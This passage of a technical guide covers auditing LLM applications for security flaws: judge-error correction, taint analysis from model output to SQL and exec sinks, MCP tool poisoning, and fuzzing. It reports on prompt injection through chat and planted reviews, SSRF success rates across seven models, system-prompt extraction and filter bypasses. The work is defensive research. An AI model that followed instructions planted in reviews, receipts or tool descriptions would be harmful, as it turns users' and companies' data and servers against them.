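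Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) recommend this correction in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. Rogan and Gladen proposed it in 1978 for estimates that rely on imperfect tests. With the judge in this example, the flagged rate is too high when the true rate is below one third and too low when it is above. Security tests often measure low rates, where false positives cause most of the error.

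The corrected figure is less certain than it looks, because the team also estimated the judge's error rates from a sample. If that sample contained 100 real successes and 100 failures, Lee and colleagues' formula gives a 95% confidence interval of about 1.5% to 13%, even with 1,000 test runs. Most of the uncertainty comes from the specificity estimate, which depends on the labelled failures. Labelling 400 failures instead of 100 narrows the interval to about 5% to 12%, so any extra labelling should go to failures first.

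*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when the judge is poor, with sensitivity and specificity adding up to little more than 1. If both were 55%, the denominator would be 0.10, and a one-point error in the flagged rate would become a ten-point error in the corrected rate. The formula can also return a negative rate, for example if the judge in the expense test flags only 3% of runs. This may be due to chance, or the judge may behave differently on these runs than it did on the labelled sample.

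The correction for the judge's errors still works when the new test has a different share of successes, but it assumes that the judge's error rates have stayed the same. They are quite likely to differ if the labels used to estimate them came from another application. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found that judges' accuracy varied with the attack, the model and the type of harm. The team should label runs from its own test and check the judge again when it changes the model or adds a new kind of attack.

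Repeated runs also raise the risk of false alarms if the team counts an input as a successful attack after one flagged run. Over the 29 runs needed to find an attack that works 10% of the time, a judge with 95% specificity has a 77% chance of flagging an input that never works, assuming its errors are independent.

Nguyen and colleagues sent each of 50 harmful requests to an old open model 100 times, without any jailbreak, and found that the success rate varied widely with the scoring method. A refusal-phrase rule counted every request as a success, a trained classifier counted 80%, and an LLM judge counted 50%. One researcher's informal reading put the figure at about 42%. Before reporting a request as a successful attack, the tester should read the flagged response or confirm the attack with an observed effect. *A Coin Flip for Safety* also recommends collecting several flagged responses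 for each request before relying on the result.

### What to record

A developer who receives a finding should be able to repeat the test and see roughly the same success rate. An exact repeat may be impossible because the model's output varies and the provider may change the model. *A Coin Flip for Safety* leaves out proprietary models partly because companies often update or withdraw them without notice. The team should record the date and time of each run and the model's full version identifier, since a product name such as "Claude" or "GPT" covers many versions.

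The settings include the temperature, the limit on response length, any random seed and any other sampling options. A seed makes some systems more repeatable, but the team should not count on it when an outside company runs the model.

The full trace runs from the original input, including the photo or sound file itself, through the assembled prompt to the final effect. For each step of an agent's work, Wu and colleagues record the model's reasoning, the tool it called, the arguments, the returned value and whether the call succeeded. To prove a vulnerability, they present the triggering prompt, this trace and evidence of the effect. Not every provider reveals a model's reasoning, but the other items are available in an instrumented copy of the application. Traces can contain passwords or personal data, so they need the same protection as the application's records.

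Application state covers everything else that could change the result: the code version, prompt template, tool descriptions, filters, account permissions, conversation history, stored memory and database contents. The simplest way to preserve it is to save a snapshot before each attack. Without one, an attack using a receipt that worked because of a message three turns earlier may seem impossible to reproduce.

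The team should also record the exact rule if the oracle is a text rule, or the model version, instructions and success threshold if it is an LLM judge. The report should give the numbers of planned runs, completed runs, successes and technical failures (such as an expired login), and the rule for stopping early.

These records also let developers test a repair. If a receipt worked in 3 of 30 runs, one clean run after the fix is almost no evidence that the fix works. The developer should restore the saved state, apply only the fix and run the same receipt at least 29 times. If the attack never succeeds, a success rate as high as the original 10% is unlikely. The developer should then try other wordings, because a filter that recognises only the reported receipt would pass the same test.

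## Auditing code for paths from model output to dangerous operations

In a static audit, the auditor checks whether model output could reach a dangerous operation if an attacker controlled that output. Static taint analysis, a technique older than LLMs, can do this for a large codebase.

### Four steps on one function

The Python code below is an invented part of the expense assistant. It answers questions about an employee's claims from a particular merchant.

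```python
1   def ask_model(prompt):
2       return client.complete(prompt)
3
4   def claims_for(question, employee_id):
5       prompt = TEMPLATE.format(question=question)
6       reply = ask_model(prompt)
7       merchant = clean_name(json.loads(reply)["merchant"])
8       sql = (f"SELECT day, amount FROM claims WHERE "
9              f"employee = {employee_id} AND merchant = '{merchant}'")
10      return db.execute(sql)
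11
12  def clean_name(text):
13      return text.replace(";", "")
```

The auditor first marks every call to the model as a source. The call on line 2 belongs to the model provider's library, so an analysis tool can recognise it from a list. The function `ask_model` passes the result on, so it is also a source.

An analyser for ordinary web applications would start from the employee's question and stop tracking the data at line 6. According to *Reachability Across the NL/PL Boundary* (2026), two mature analysers, CodeQL and Semgrep, treat the return value of a model call as opaque and never as a source. Treating the reply as a new source lets the analyser resume tracking without working out how data flows through the prompt.

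The next step is to list the sinks. The only one in this code is `db.execute`, and only its first argument, the text of the command, is dangerous. A list for the whole assistant would also include the web request in the page-fetching tool.

The analyser then follows tainted data forward from the sources and works backward from the sinks, and both searches reach `claims_for`. Inside that function, the reply becomes `merchant`, `merchant` becomes part of `sql`, and `sql` reaches the database.

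Finally, the auditor discards paths that an attacker cannot use. If the model's only input were a fixed request for a report title, sent by a nightly job, an attacker could not influence the reply. Here, line 5 puts the employee's question into the prompt, so the auditor keeps the path.

The auditor can also discard a path if the code checks the data properly. The function `clean_name` is not a sufficient check because it removes semicolons, which separate SQL commands, but leaves quotation marks in place. A quotation mark in the merchant's name would end the text value on line 9, and the database would read the rest of the name as part of the search condition. An attacker could use this to widen the search to everyone's claims without adding a second command.

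The path is therefore a finding. The developer can fix it with a parameterised query so that model output no longer reaches the first argument of `db.execute`.

### Which weakness to report

MITRE's *CWE-1426* covers products that do not adequately validate the output of a generative AI component. OWASP's *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling* (2025) describes the same failure and compares it to giving users indirect access to extra functionality.

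Despite the close match, MITRE discourages analysts from assigning CWE-1426 to real vulnerabilities. It tells them to look for a well-known underlying weakness, such as code injection (CWE-94) when a program executes model output. On that advice, the flaw in `claims_for` is SQL injection. MITRE compares these cases to second-order SQL injection, in which an attacker's text is stored in a database and a program later inserts it into a query as though it were safe.

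An auditor who searches vulnerability databases for CWE-1426 will therefore find very little. GCVE's public database entry for it, *Improper Validation of Generative AI Output*, listed three vulnerabilities in a July 2026 copy. By contrast, *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* (2026) examined 295 GitHub security advisories for LLM-related packages and found 99 different CWE identifiers. Code injection was the most common, with 24 occurrences, and the paper found no distinct LLM-specific implementation weakness. A team should file each finding under the weakness at its sink and record separately that the data came through a model.

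### LLMSmith and the search for call chains

An earlier tool, LLMSmith, focused on sinks that execute code. In *Demystifying RCE Vulnerabilities in LLM-Integrated Apps*, Liu, Deng and colleagues (2024) applied it to frameworks such as LangChain and LlamaIndex, which are libraries for building LLM-integrated applications. A flaw in a framework can affect every application that calls the vulnerable function.

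According to slides from the security conference Black Hat (2024), LLMSmith first finds each call to a dangerous function, such as Python's `exec`, which runs a string as code. It then searches backwards, across files, for functions that could lead to that call, until it reaches one meant for application developers. It uses special rules to handle some of the calls that do not appear explicitly in the code. The researchers then test the resulting call chains.

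One call chain in LangChain began at a function that creates an agent to answer questions about spreadsheet files. That function called a second one, which gave the agent a tool for running Python, and the tool called `exec`. A developer who only wanted users to query a spreadsheet could therefore have let the model run code on the server.

LLMSmith extracted 51 chains from 11 frameworks in about 20 seconds, and 13.7% of them were false positives. The researchers identified 20 vulnerabilities, and the frameworks' developers confirmed 17 of them. The researchers also tried to attack 51 real applications that might be affected and succeeded against 17. The other 34 may still be vulnerable, because varying model responses, defences against malicious prompts, isolated processes and restricted network access can stop an attack without removing the flaw.

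A call chain is weaker evidence than a data path. It shows that calling a public function can lead to `exec`, but not that the string to be executed comes from the model. Relying on call chains works for code execution because few functions run arbitrary code, and the ones in an agent framework that do often run code written by the model. It would work poorly for file access, because many programs open files with harmless arguments.

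### TaintP2X

*TaintP2X* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses an existing Python analyser, Pysa, to trace the data itself, and covers more kinds of sink. Its sources are 49 standard interfaces from model providers such as OpenAI and Anthropic, and 48 from gateways, which are libraries that sit between an application and a provider. Its 236 sinks include functions that run code or commands, access files, query databases and send web requests.

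Many applications call the model through their own wrapper, such as `ask_model`. TaintP2X searches the code for the 97 known interfaces, including renamed imports, and extracts the surrounding function or class. It sends this code to an LLM (DeepSeek-V3 in the experiments) and asks whether the function acts as a source. If so, the LLM returns a description that the tool adds to its list.

After tracing, TaintP2X discards paths in two ways. First, it reconstructs each prompt and drops the path if the prompt consists only of fixed text. It keeps prompts that contain user input, a function parameter or another changing value. This can keep some prompts that never change, because a parameter may receive the same constant every time. Second, an LLM reads the functions along the path, and the path is dropped if the LLM judges that a check makes the data safe.

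He and colleagues measured what each part contributed when they scanned 4,772 code repositories:

| Parts of TaintP2X in use | Candidates reported | Real | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracing from known interfaces | 218 | 79 | 139 | 36% |
| Tracing, with LLM-inferred wrappers | 263 | 95 | 168 | 36% |
| The same, with LLM review of checks | 132 | 85 | 47 | 64% |
| The same, with the test for attacker influence | 114 | 78 | 36 | 68% |

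The inferred wrappers added 16 real candidates and 29 false alarms. The LLM review then removed 121 false alarms and ten real candidates, and the last step removed 11 false alarms and seven real candidates. These counts imply that the two pruning steps lost 17 of the 95 real candidates, although He and colleagues report only four false negatives for the complete tool. A team that uses an LLM to discard paths should read a sample of the discarded paths.

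Three security experts reviewed 100 sampled paths, and their agreement with the judgements of the tool's LLM reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.85, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

From 41,266 GitHub repositories that contained both a model client and a sensitive function, He and colleagues kept the 4,772 with at least 50 stars. They report 101 paths in 75 projects: 74 to code or command execution, 15 to files, nine to web requests, two to email and one to a SQL query. They do not explain how the 101 paths relate to the 78 real candidates in the table.

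The 75 projects are 1.6% of those scanned, but this is a poor estimate of the share that are vulnerable. The researchers do not report checking the repositories in which the tool found nothing, and the tool missed eight of 35 known flaws in a separate comparison.

### What an unconfirmed path means

He and colleagues reported 40 issues to developers, who had confirmed seven and fixed five of those by publication. The other 33 were not necessarily false alarms, so the tool's precision can't be calculated from these figures.

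The researchers did not report some real paths to developers, mainly because an advisory or the documentation already described the problem, the impact was low, or the code was only a test or demonstration. A documented danger can still be serious. *Exec on untrusted LLM output leading to arbitrary code execution* (2024), from the security company HiddenLayer, describes a LlamaIndex function that passes model output to `exec`. The function's description includes the warning "definitely security holes", and HiddenLayer rated the vulnerability's severity 8.8 out of 10.

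Developers may also ignore a report, or reject it for reasons largely unrelated to whether the path exists. *Security Debt in LLM Agent Applications* (Shen, Dai et al., 2025) covers 221 vulnerabilities in 50 popular open-source agent applications. Developers ignored or disputed 52 of them and acknowledged another ten without fixing them. One LlamaIndex developer wrote, "There will ALWAYS be exploits when you have something like text to SQL", and said that people who build on the feature must use it safely. If the company behind the expense assistant used that feature, it would have to add the protection itself.

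A developer's silence, however, does not show that a path is exploitable. According to He and colleagues, their false alarms had three causes. The tool sometimes mistook an unrelated function for a model call. It also flagged operations that were harmless with the settings in use, such as starting a program without a command shell. In other cases, a check that operated only at run time blocked the path.

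A team with a working copy of the application can usually settle the matter by replacing the model's reply with a hand-written one, as in an assumed-breach test, and watching the sink. If a quotation mark in the merchant's name changes the structure of the query in `claims_for`, the code is faulty. If a check blocks the reply, the audit report should name that check. Measuring how easily an attacker can get the model to produce such a reply requires a separate test.

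### The same code with seven models

*From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* (Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian, 2026) made that measurement on seven models for one flaw, server-side request forgery (SSRF), in which an attacker gets a server to send requests on the attacker's behalf. The test application, TicketOracle, answers questions about concerts. Its model has one tool, which fetches any web address the model supplies. The server that runs TicketOracle also runs an administrative interface that accepts only local requests, so the assistant can reach it but an outsider cannot.

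In four scenarios, the attacker typed instructions into the chat to find out whether a network port was open, read user records, delete data, or make a change through an address that returns an empty response. In the fifth, the attacker planted instructions in a concert review, which the assistant read when another user asked about the concert.

The table gives successes out of ten. The first five result columns come from the version with an ordinary prompt. The last comes from a version whose prompt listed the permitted addresses and included an instruction to refuse all others.

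| Model | Port | Records | Deletion | Empty response | Planted review | Planted review, stricter prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 6 | 10 |
| Qwen3 Coder 480B | 9 | 10 | 10 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-oss 120B | 3 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 0 | 7 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
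| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A static audit would report the same path in every row, leading from the model's reply to an unchecked web request. Whether the attack worked depended heavily on the model and, for some models, on the attacker's goal. GPT-oss deleted data every time but never revealed the user records, so a tester who tried only to read records would have wrongly judged it resistant to the attack.

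TicketOracle reaches its models through a gateway, and its operator can switch models without changing the application. Switching from Claude Opus 4.6 to Llama 3.3 would have raised the success rate of typed attacks from zero to 100%. An audit report should therefore rate the code flaw by what the sink can do, and report the measured success rate separately with the model version.

Ten failed attacks are weak evidence that the newer models are safe, especially since Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian ran all ten trials of each scenario in one conversation. The trials were therefore not independent, and Claude's refusals became shorter and firmer as the attempts continued. They also did not tune their attacks to individual models. Except in the empty-response scenario, they counted a trial as a success only if the assistant repeated the result to the user, so the figures may leave out some requests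 that did reach the administrative interface.

The stricter prompt stopped all the typed attacks on every model. The planted review still worked on Llama in all ten trials, up from six with the ordinary prompt. The researchers conclude that the stricter prompt made this attack more effective. However, they had also added text to the review to get around the list of permitted addresses, and that change could explain the increase.

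In either case, the list was only an instruction to the model. The researchers recommend letting the model choose a concert and having the application's code build the address from a validated identifier.

### What the analysis misses

Taint analysis can lose a path when Python decides at run time which function to call. He and colleagues name reflection, dynamic imports and code generated at run time as limits of their tool. Agents often work this way, because the program looks up a tool by the name in the model's reply:

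```python
result = TOOLS[reply["tool"]](**reply["arguments"])
```

The line's target function is chosen at run time, so an analyser that cannot list the possible functions will stop there. The auditor can work around this by marking the parameters of every registered tool as sources, which for the expense assistant means the parameters of just two functions.

Custom wrappers cause a similar problem. TaintP2X can infer a wrapper if the code inside it uses one of the 97 known interfaces, but it may miss a wrapper that sends a plain web request to the provider. Searching the code for the provider's web address, or for the setting that stores its access key, should reveal these requests.

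Checks are harder to judge because whether they are adequate depends on how the dangerous operation will interpret the data. He et al. found a component for ComfyUI, an image-generation program, that runs Python code written by a model. The component rejected code containing forbidden names, but the researchers got a model to produce code that wrote a file using a function not on the list. gpt-engineer, a coding agent, checked that each file path began with the permitted folder, but it did so before the operating system resolved the path, so a path that passed could still lead to a different folder.

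LangChain's developers had similar trouble with PALChain, a module that solves arithmetic problems by running Python code from the model. According to Shen and colleagues, the developers blocked dangerous functions and had to extend the block more than once as researchers found ways around it. They eventually acknowledged that filtering out forbidden code could not guarantee safety, and moved the module to an experimental package. An auditor should be suspicious of any check that lists what is forbidden. It is much easier to assess a check that lists what is permitted and is applied to the data in its final form, just before the sink.

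Some flaws involve no code sink that tainted data could corrupt. Suppose the developer of `claims_for` switches to a parameterised query but forgets the condition on the employee number. The analyser would rightly report that model output cannot change the command, yet any employee could request a colleague's claims. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian describe a public case in which a shop's chatbot looked up orders by number without checking who was asking. The order numbers followed a predictable pattern, and the chatbot revealed other customers' email and delivery addresses. To find such flaws, the auditor has to read each tool's code and check that it compares the record's owner with the logged-in user.

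Outside data can also reach a sink without passing through the model. Shen and colleagues describe a LangChain component that loads a website by fetching every address in the site's index. An attacker who controlled the index could add addresses inside the company's network. An auditor who marked only model output as a source would miss this path, so the team should also run a conventional taint analysis with uploads and fetched pages as sources. The analyser must also cover every language in the application. TaintP2X reads only Python and would miss JavaScript that displays model output unsafely in a browser.

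### How common these flaws are, and how often repairs fail

Of the 221 vulnerabilities Shen and colleagues studied, 48 were code injection, 39 let an attacker reach files outside the intended folder, and 35 were authentication or authorisation failures. Code injection was also the most severe type, with an average score of 9.24 out of 10.

The most common single cause, with 52 vulnerabilities (24%), was model output that went straight into a tool's arguments without adequate filtering. Another 95 vulnerabilities arose in the user interface, from causes that also occur in applications without a model. A team that audits only the paths from model output would therefore miss most of the vulnerabilities in this collection.

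These shares describe disclosed vulnerabilities in the most popular open-source projects. They partly reflect where researchers chose to look, and they do not measure the proportion of all agents that are vulnerable.

Developers tried to mitigate 159 of the study's 221 vulnerabilities, but 43 of those remained exploitable. In 24 of the 43 cases, attackers could bypass the checks that developers had added. In another 17, developers had only published a warning or moved the code to an experimental package. Grouped by type of vulnerability, 24 of the 43 involved model output that reached a tool. The study had only 52 vulnerabilities of this type, so nearly half of them were still exploitable after an attempted fix.

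Shen and colleagues attribute many of these failures to a conflict between security and function, because an agent that writes software has to run code. A container can protect the server in that case, but it would do little to protect the expense assistant's claims database, which the query tool needs to access. The parameterised query and a restricted database account would protect the database better, and an auditor can verify both without running the model.

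## Auditing prompt templates and tool descriptions

Once an auditor has found a path from the model's reply to a dangerous operation, they need to find out who can influence that reply. The prompt template shows which outside text the program gives to the model, and whether the developer has put secrets or access rules in the prompt. Tool descriptions need a similar review because the model uses them to choose a tool and write its arguments.

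### Reviewing a template

The auditor lists every placeholder, notes who controls its content, and checks what the program does with the reply. The auditor also reads the fixed text for secrets and for rules about who may do what. An invented template for the expense assistant has ten lines:

```text
1   You are the expense-claims assistant.
2   You are helping {display_name}, employee number {employee_id}.
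3   Never show claims that belong to anyone else.
4   The claims database needs this access key: {db_key}
5   You can use these tools: {tool_descriptions}
6   Conversation so far: {history}
7   Text on the uploaded receipt: {receipt_text}
8   Question: {question}
9   Reply in JSON with the fields "tool" and "arguments".
10  For claims, the arguments are employee number, merchant and key.
```

The reply determines the tool call, so anyone who can influence the reply may be able to influence the call.

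| Placeholder | Who controls its content | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| `display_name` | The employee, who can edit it in the staff directory | Untrusted, although it looks like company data |
| `employee_id` | The login system | Trusted |
| `db_key` | The company | A secret |
| `tool_descriptions` | The company, or an outside supplier of a tool | Needs its own review |
| `history` | The employee, and whoever wrote the receipts and web pages in earlier turns | Untrusted |
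| `receipt_text` | Whoever wrote the receipt | Untrusted |
| `question` | The employee | Untrusted |

The access key on line 4 is a defect because outsiders may be able to extract any part of the prompt. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that people extracted the full system prompts of Bing Chat and Snapchat's My AI in 2023. The developer can fix the template by deleting line 4 and having the program attach the key when it calls the tool. The developer should also revoke the old key, because copies may remain in the logs of the company and the model provider.

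The employee number is a less obvious defect. The model supplies it as an argument, and only the instruction on line 3 discourages the model from supplying a colleague's number. The repaired program accepts the merchant's name from the model but takes the employee number from the login session:

```python
find_claims(merchant=reply["arguments"]["merchant"],
            employee_id=session.employee_id)
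```

Line 10 then lists the merchant as the only argument. Line 3 can stay, since it may prevent some confusing answers, but the protection no longer depends on it. To find similar defects, the auditor can imagine deleting each rule in turn. If a user could then do something forbidden, the rule should be enforced in code.

The auditor should also compare the reply format specified in the prompt with the code that parses the reply. *A Taxonomy of Prompt Defects in LLM Systems* (2025) describes a prompt that specifies one style of field name when the parser expects another. This mismatch is usually just a bug, but it becomes a security flaw if the program skips its checks when parsing fails.

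### Which placeholders influence the output

One person can review seven placeholders by hand and treat every untrusted one as dangerous. A company with hundreds of templates would want a program to do this, but ordinary program analysis cannot determine which placeholders influence a model's output. An analyser can use a summary of how a library function's inputs relate to its result, but an LLM call has no such fixed relation. Depending on the template, the same question might be translated almost word for word, reduced to a single-digit rating, or turned into executable code.

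An analyser that treats every placeholder as influential raises many false alarms. If it treats none as influential, it misses every flaw that depends on one. Xu, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Crossing the NL/PL Divide*, developed a taxonomy to give analysers a better choice. It places each placeholder on a scale according to how much of its content survives in the output:

- The output repeats the exact wording.
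- The output keeps the meaning but changes the words.
- The output keeps only the main points, as in a summary.
- The output reflects only a signal, such as a score of 4 for a product review.
- The output shows no trace of the placeholder.

The taxonomy also separates prose, structured data and executable output, because the same degree of influence is more dangerous in a SQL command than in a paragraph. In the first version of the study, Xu and colleagues applied 24 labels, such as "Translation" and "Ignored", to 9,083 placeholders from 4,154 Python files. An LLM inferred a plausible value for each placeholder from the surrounding code, a model answered the completed prompt, and an LLM labelled the result. About 15% of placeholders left no trace in the output.

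To find vulnerabilities, the method discards placeholders whose labels all indicate no influence. For the rest, an LLM reads the source code and judges whether an attacker could use the model's output to hijack a particular sink. The researchers tested this on 62 files containing dangerous operations. Three reviewers examined 353 placeholder-sink pairs and found, by majority vote, that attacker-influenced content could reach the sink in 110 of them.

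The table gives the results from the first version. Precision is the share of reported combinations that were real, and recall is the share of the 110 real ones that the method reported.

| Method | Precision | Recall | False alarms | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat every placeholder as influential | 31.2% | 100% | 243 | 0 |
| Use the labels alone | 34.6% | 98.2% | 204 | 2 |
| Ask an LLM, given the code, prompt and output | 75.9% | 80.0% | 28 | 22 |
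| Ask the same LLM, but add the labels | 89.7% | 70.9% | 9 | 32 |
| Discard by label, then ask an LLM about the code | 98.0% | 87.3% | 2 | 14 |

The labels alone removed only 39 of the 243 false alarms. Most of the others involved output that never reached the sink, which has to be checked in the code. The comparison does not include the code-reading stage on its own, so it is unclear how much of the last row's improvement came from the labels. The evidence is also limited because, of the 110 real vulnerabilities among the 353 combinations, 44 came from just five files with command injection.

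The researchers later revised the study, named the method PRISM and added a 25th label. PRISM's F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, is 81.7% in the revision, down from 92.3% in the first version. An LLM that worked from the code scored 62.8%, down from 77.9%. The revision covers four model families, so its lower scores are probably a better guide for a team using another model.

A label describes what the model did with one value. A model that ignores an ordinary merchant's address might still follow an instruction hidden in an address, so the team should also record calls with hostile values. Xu and colleagues did this for six prompt-injection issues in OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework. The labels showed that the input influenced the model before each fix and that the model ignored or refused it afterwards. The researchers used only issues they could still reproduce,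 and the others no longer worked on the models they tried.

### Sightline and calibrated pruning

PRISM needs an LLM to label every placeholder. *Sightline* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead measures what happens inside a model. When a transformer, the usual kind of LLM, produces a token, components called attention heads each assign weights to earlier tokens, which control how much information the head takes from each one.

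Sightline runs a recorded prompt and its output through an open model once. As the model processes the output, Sightline measures each attention head's average and highest attention weight on the placeholder, and the placeholder's share of the weight on the whole prompt. A statistical model trained on labelled calls combines these measurements into a score.

The raw weights would not be enough, because a head can put a heavy weight on a punctuation mark that has no effect on the answer. The researchers also proved that a token with a very small weight can still influence the answer. Sightline therefore needs a threshold with a known risk of discarding an influential placeholder.

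To set this threshold, the researchers group labelled calls by repository, counting copies of a repository as part of the same group. They randomly pick one influential placeholder from each of *n* groups and rank the picks by score. For a permitted miss rate α, the threshold is the *k*-th lowest score, where

*k* = ⌊α(*n* + 1)⌋.

Sightline discards any placeholder that scores below the threshold. If new calls come from the same population as the labelled ones, an influential placeholder has at most a *k*/(*n* + 1) chance of scoring below it, which is no greater than α. With 1,000 groups and α = 1%, the threshold is the tenth-lowest score. With fewer than 99 groups, *k* is zero, so Sightline cannot discard anything at that miss rate.

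The researchers tested Sightline with four open models on calls from 2,103 groups of repositories excluded from its training data. Calibrated at 1%, it missed about 1% of influential placeholders and discarded 43.9% to 65.6% of those without influence, depending on the model. The best competing method for each model discarded 22.4% to 37.7%. In a separate test, Sightline detected all 476 cases in which a unique value planted in a placeholder reappeared in the output.

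Only 12% to 14% of the placeholders had no influence, so discarding about half of those would shorten an auditor's list by roughly 5% to 9%. For most templates, an auditor can reasonably treat every placeholder as influential and lose little time.

Sightline may be more useful for monitoring an agent at run time, when taint spreads from one step to the next. With the permitted miss rate raised to 5%, it removed half of the unnecessary taint labels in recorded agent runs under attack, and a rule that blocked actions with untrusted labels still stopped all 34 attack calls.

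Commercial models do not expose their attention weights, but an open model can process their recorded prompts and outputs instead. Across twelve pairings, this changed accuracy by between −4.2 and +3.2 points compared with reading the original model's attention weights. The test used small open models in place of closed ones, so the result may not hold for a large commercial model. The method took 0.12 to 0.20 seconds per call, while a single LLM labeller took about 13 seconds and cost $0.041 per placeholder.

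The 1% miss rate is an average over calls that resemble the labelled ones. Attackers choose unusual input, so the rate does not estimate the chance of missing an attack.

### Tool descriptions as instructions

Line 5 of the expense assistant's template inserts the tool descriptions, which the model treats much like the rest of its instructions. Many applications obtain these descriptions through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024. An MCP server is a program that offers tools and supplies each one's name, description and input format. The model does not receive the tools' code.

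A supplier can therefore influence the model without adding anything suspicious to the code. For example, the description of an outside currency converter might include an instruction to attach the employee's recent claims to every request. This attack is known as tool poisoning. According to *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (2026), malicious instructions can be in a tool's description or other metadata, so the auditor should read the parameter descriptions too. It is safest to collect this text from a live connection to the server, because the documentation may be out of date.

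Next, the auditor compares the description with what the tool can do. If the page-fetching tool accepts any address, adding "use only for hotels" to its description does not remove the excessive permission.

Descriptions can also be vague or wrong without any malice. In *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give the example "Process local files", which could mean searching, renaming or deleting them. In another example, a tool described as a weather query also saves the city, updates the user's profile and reports the query to an analytics service. A model that has only the description cannot account for these effects when it chooses the tool.

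### Measured audits of MCP servers

Shi, Zhang and colleagues built a checker that gives an LLM each tool's description and the relevant code. It asks the LLM once whether they match and once whether they conflict, because the wording of the question can bias the answer. If the two answers are inconsistent, the checker uses another prompt to decide. Across 19,200 tools from 2,214 servers, it flagged 9.93% of descriptions as not matching the code. Most commonly, the description overstated what the tool could do. These mismatches are often reliability problems rather than vulnerabilities, and the percentage depends on the checker's error rate.

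A larger audit looked mainly for insecure code and configuration. *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) collected all 21,643 servers in the public MCP registry and scanned the source code of 14,353 of them with text patterns. The scanner reported a high-severity problem in 11.14% of the scanned servers. After Kraishan checked a sample by hand and corrected for false alarms, the estimate fell to about 7.6%. Most of the remaining cases were servers that accept network connections without authentication.

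The scanner's precision varied greatly by type of flaw. In samples of 42 reports per type, 39 were correct for unpinned dependencies, but only 10 for excessive permissions and 7 for command injection. A text pattern can detect a missing version number, but not how the program later uses a string or a permission. Kraishan did not measure precision for the patterns that look for hidden instructions in descriptions, so a clean result from such a scanner would be weak evidence that there are none.

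An audit can also go out of date without anyone noticing. Among the 8,900 servers with more than one published version, 51.1% changed their advertised description, packages or network address. For 40.6%, at least one such change was silent, meaning that the description or destination changed but the server's identifiers did not. Many of these changes may be harmless corrections, but 370 servers moved their network address to a different host under the same registry name. The registry does not record tool definitions, so its version history cannot show that a tool's description has changed.

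To detect such changes, the team can save the full tool definitions during the audit and have the application compare them with the server's current definitions each time it connects. If anything differs, the application should disable the tool until somebody has reviewed it. This check does not detect changes to the server's code that leave the tool definitions the same. For a tool with access to sensitive data, the company would be safer running its own copy of the server, pinned to one version.

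### Security warnings in descriptions

Developers can also use tool descriptions for defence. In *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions*, Shi, Fu and colleagues (2026) collected the descriptions of 1,856 tools from 100 popular servers. About 65% stated only the tool's basic function, and 7% contained security guidance. The researchers also gathered 53 vulnerabilities in MCP servers, 43 of which were taint-style.

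One tool, whose whole description was "Convert a webpage to markdown", had a server-side request forgery (SSRF) flaw. A developer later blocked private addresses, but a user pointed out that attackers could still bypass the check.

The SpellSmith defence rewrites a tool's description without changing its code. The new description names the sensitive operation, the arguments that may contain untrusted data, the likely types of vulnerability and the requests that the model should refuse. In a separate reflection step, the model reconsiders the user's intent and the proposed arguments before the program calls the tool.

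The test used 792 malicious prompts against GPT-4o, now an old model. The table shows how many succeeded at least once, calculated from the published percentages.

| Text added to the description | Without reflection | With reflection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 506 (63.9%) | 25 (3.2%) |
| General warning about taint-style flaws | 225 (28.4%) | 12 (1.5%) |
| Warning about the wrong vulnerability | 101 (12.8%) | 4 (0.5%) |
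| Warning about the vulnerability SpellSmith identified | 72 (9.1%) | 1 (0.1%) |

A warning about the wrong vulnerability worked almost as well as the one SpellSmith wrote, so much of the benefit seems to come from making the model more cautious rather than from telling it exactly what to avoid. The experiment measured only successful attacks, not refusals of legitimate requests, so a model that refused every request would have a perfect score. It also used the same prompts in every condition, so the attacker could not adapt to the new descriptions.

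The vulnerable code remains in place, and anyone who can call the server directly bypasses the warning. SpellSmith could help while a company waits for a repair, since the fixes in the study changed 204 lines of code on average, but it would not justify closing the finding.

An auditor can confirm by reading a template that it contains no access key, but not that the model will follow its instructions. The auditor should therefore list every sentence in the templates and tool descriptions that serves as a safeguard, and give the list to whoever tests the running application. The testers should try to make the model violate each sentence in at least one test, and the team should repeat those tests whenever the wording or the model changes.

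## Fuzzing the running application

An auditor can tell from the code that a quotation mark in the merchant's name would change the expense assistant's database query, but not whether any question an employee might type would make the model return a name containing one. A fuzzer searches for such a question by sending the running application many inputs and recording the result of each.

### The fuzzing loop

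In a test of the expense assistant's query tool, a fuzzer might work through this cycle:

1. The tester supplies a few ordinary starting inputs, called seeds, such as "How much have I claimed for Harbour Taxis?"
2. The fuzzer restores the test database, sends one input to the assistant, and records the tool calls and the SQL.
3. An oracle compares the structure of the SQL with the structure the developer intended. If they differ, the fuzzer saves the input and the trace as a finding.
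4. Otherwise, the fuzzer scores the input using feedback from the run, such as whether the model called the query tool and whether punctuation in the question survived in the merchant's name.
5. The fuzzer selects a high-scoring input from those it has tried so far.
6. It mutates that input, which means changing part of it, and returns to step 2.

A black-box fuzzer works only from the application's replies, without the internal feedback that a greybox fuzzer uses in step 4. Greybox fuzzing has a strong record on conventional software. *VeriGrey* (Zhang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) cites OSS-Fuzz, a fuzzing service that has found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in about 1,000 open-source projects.

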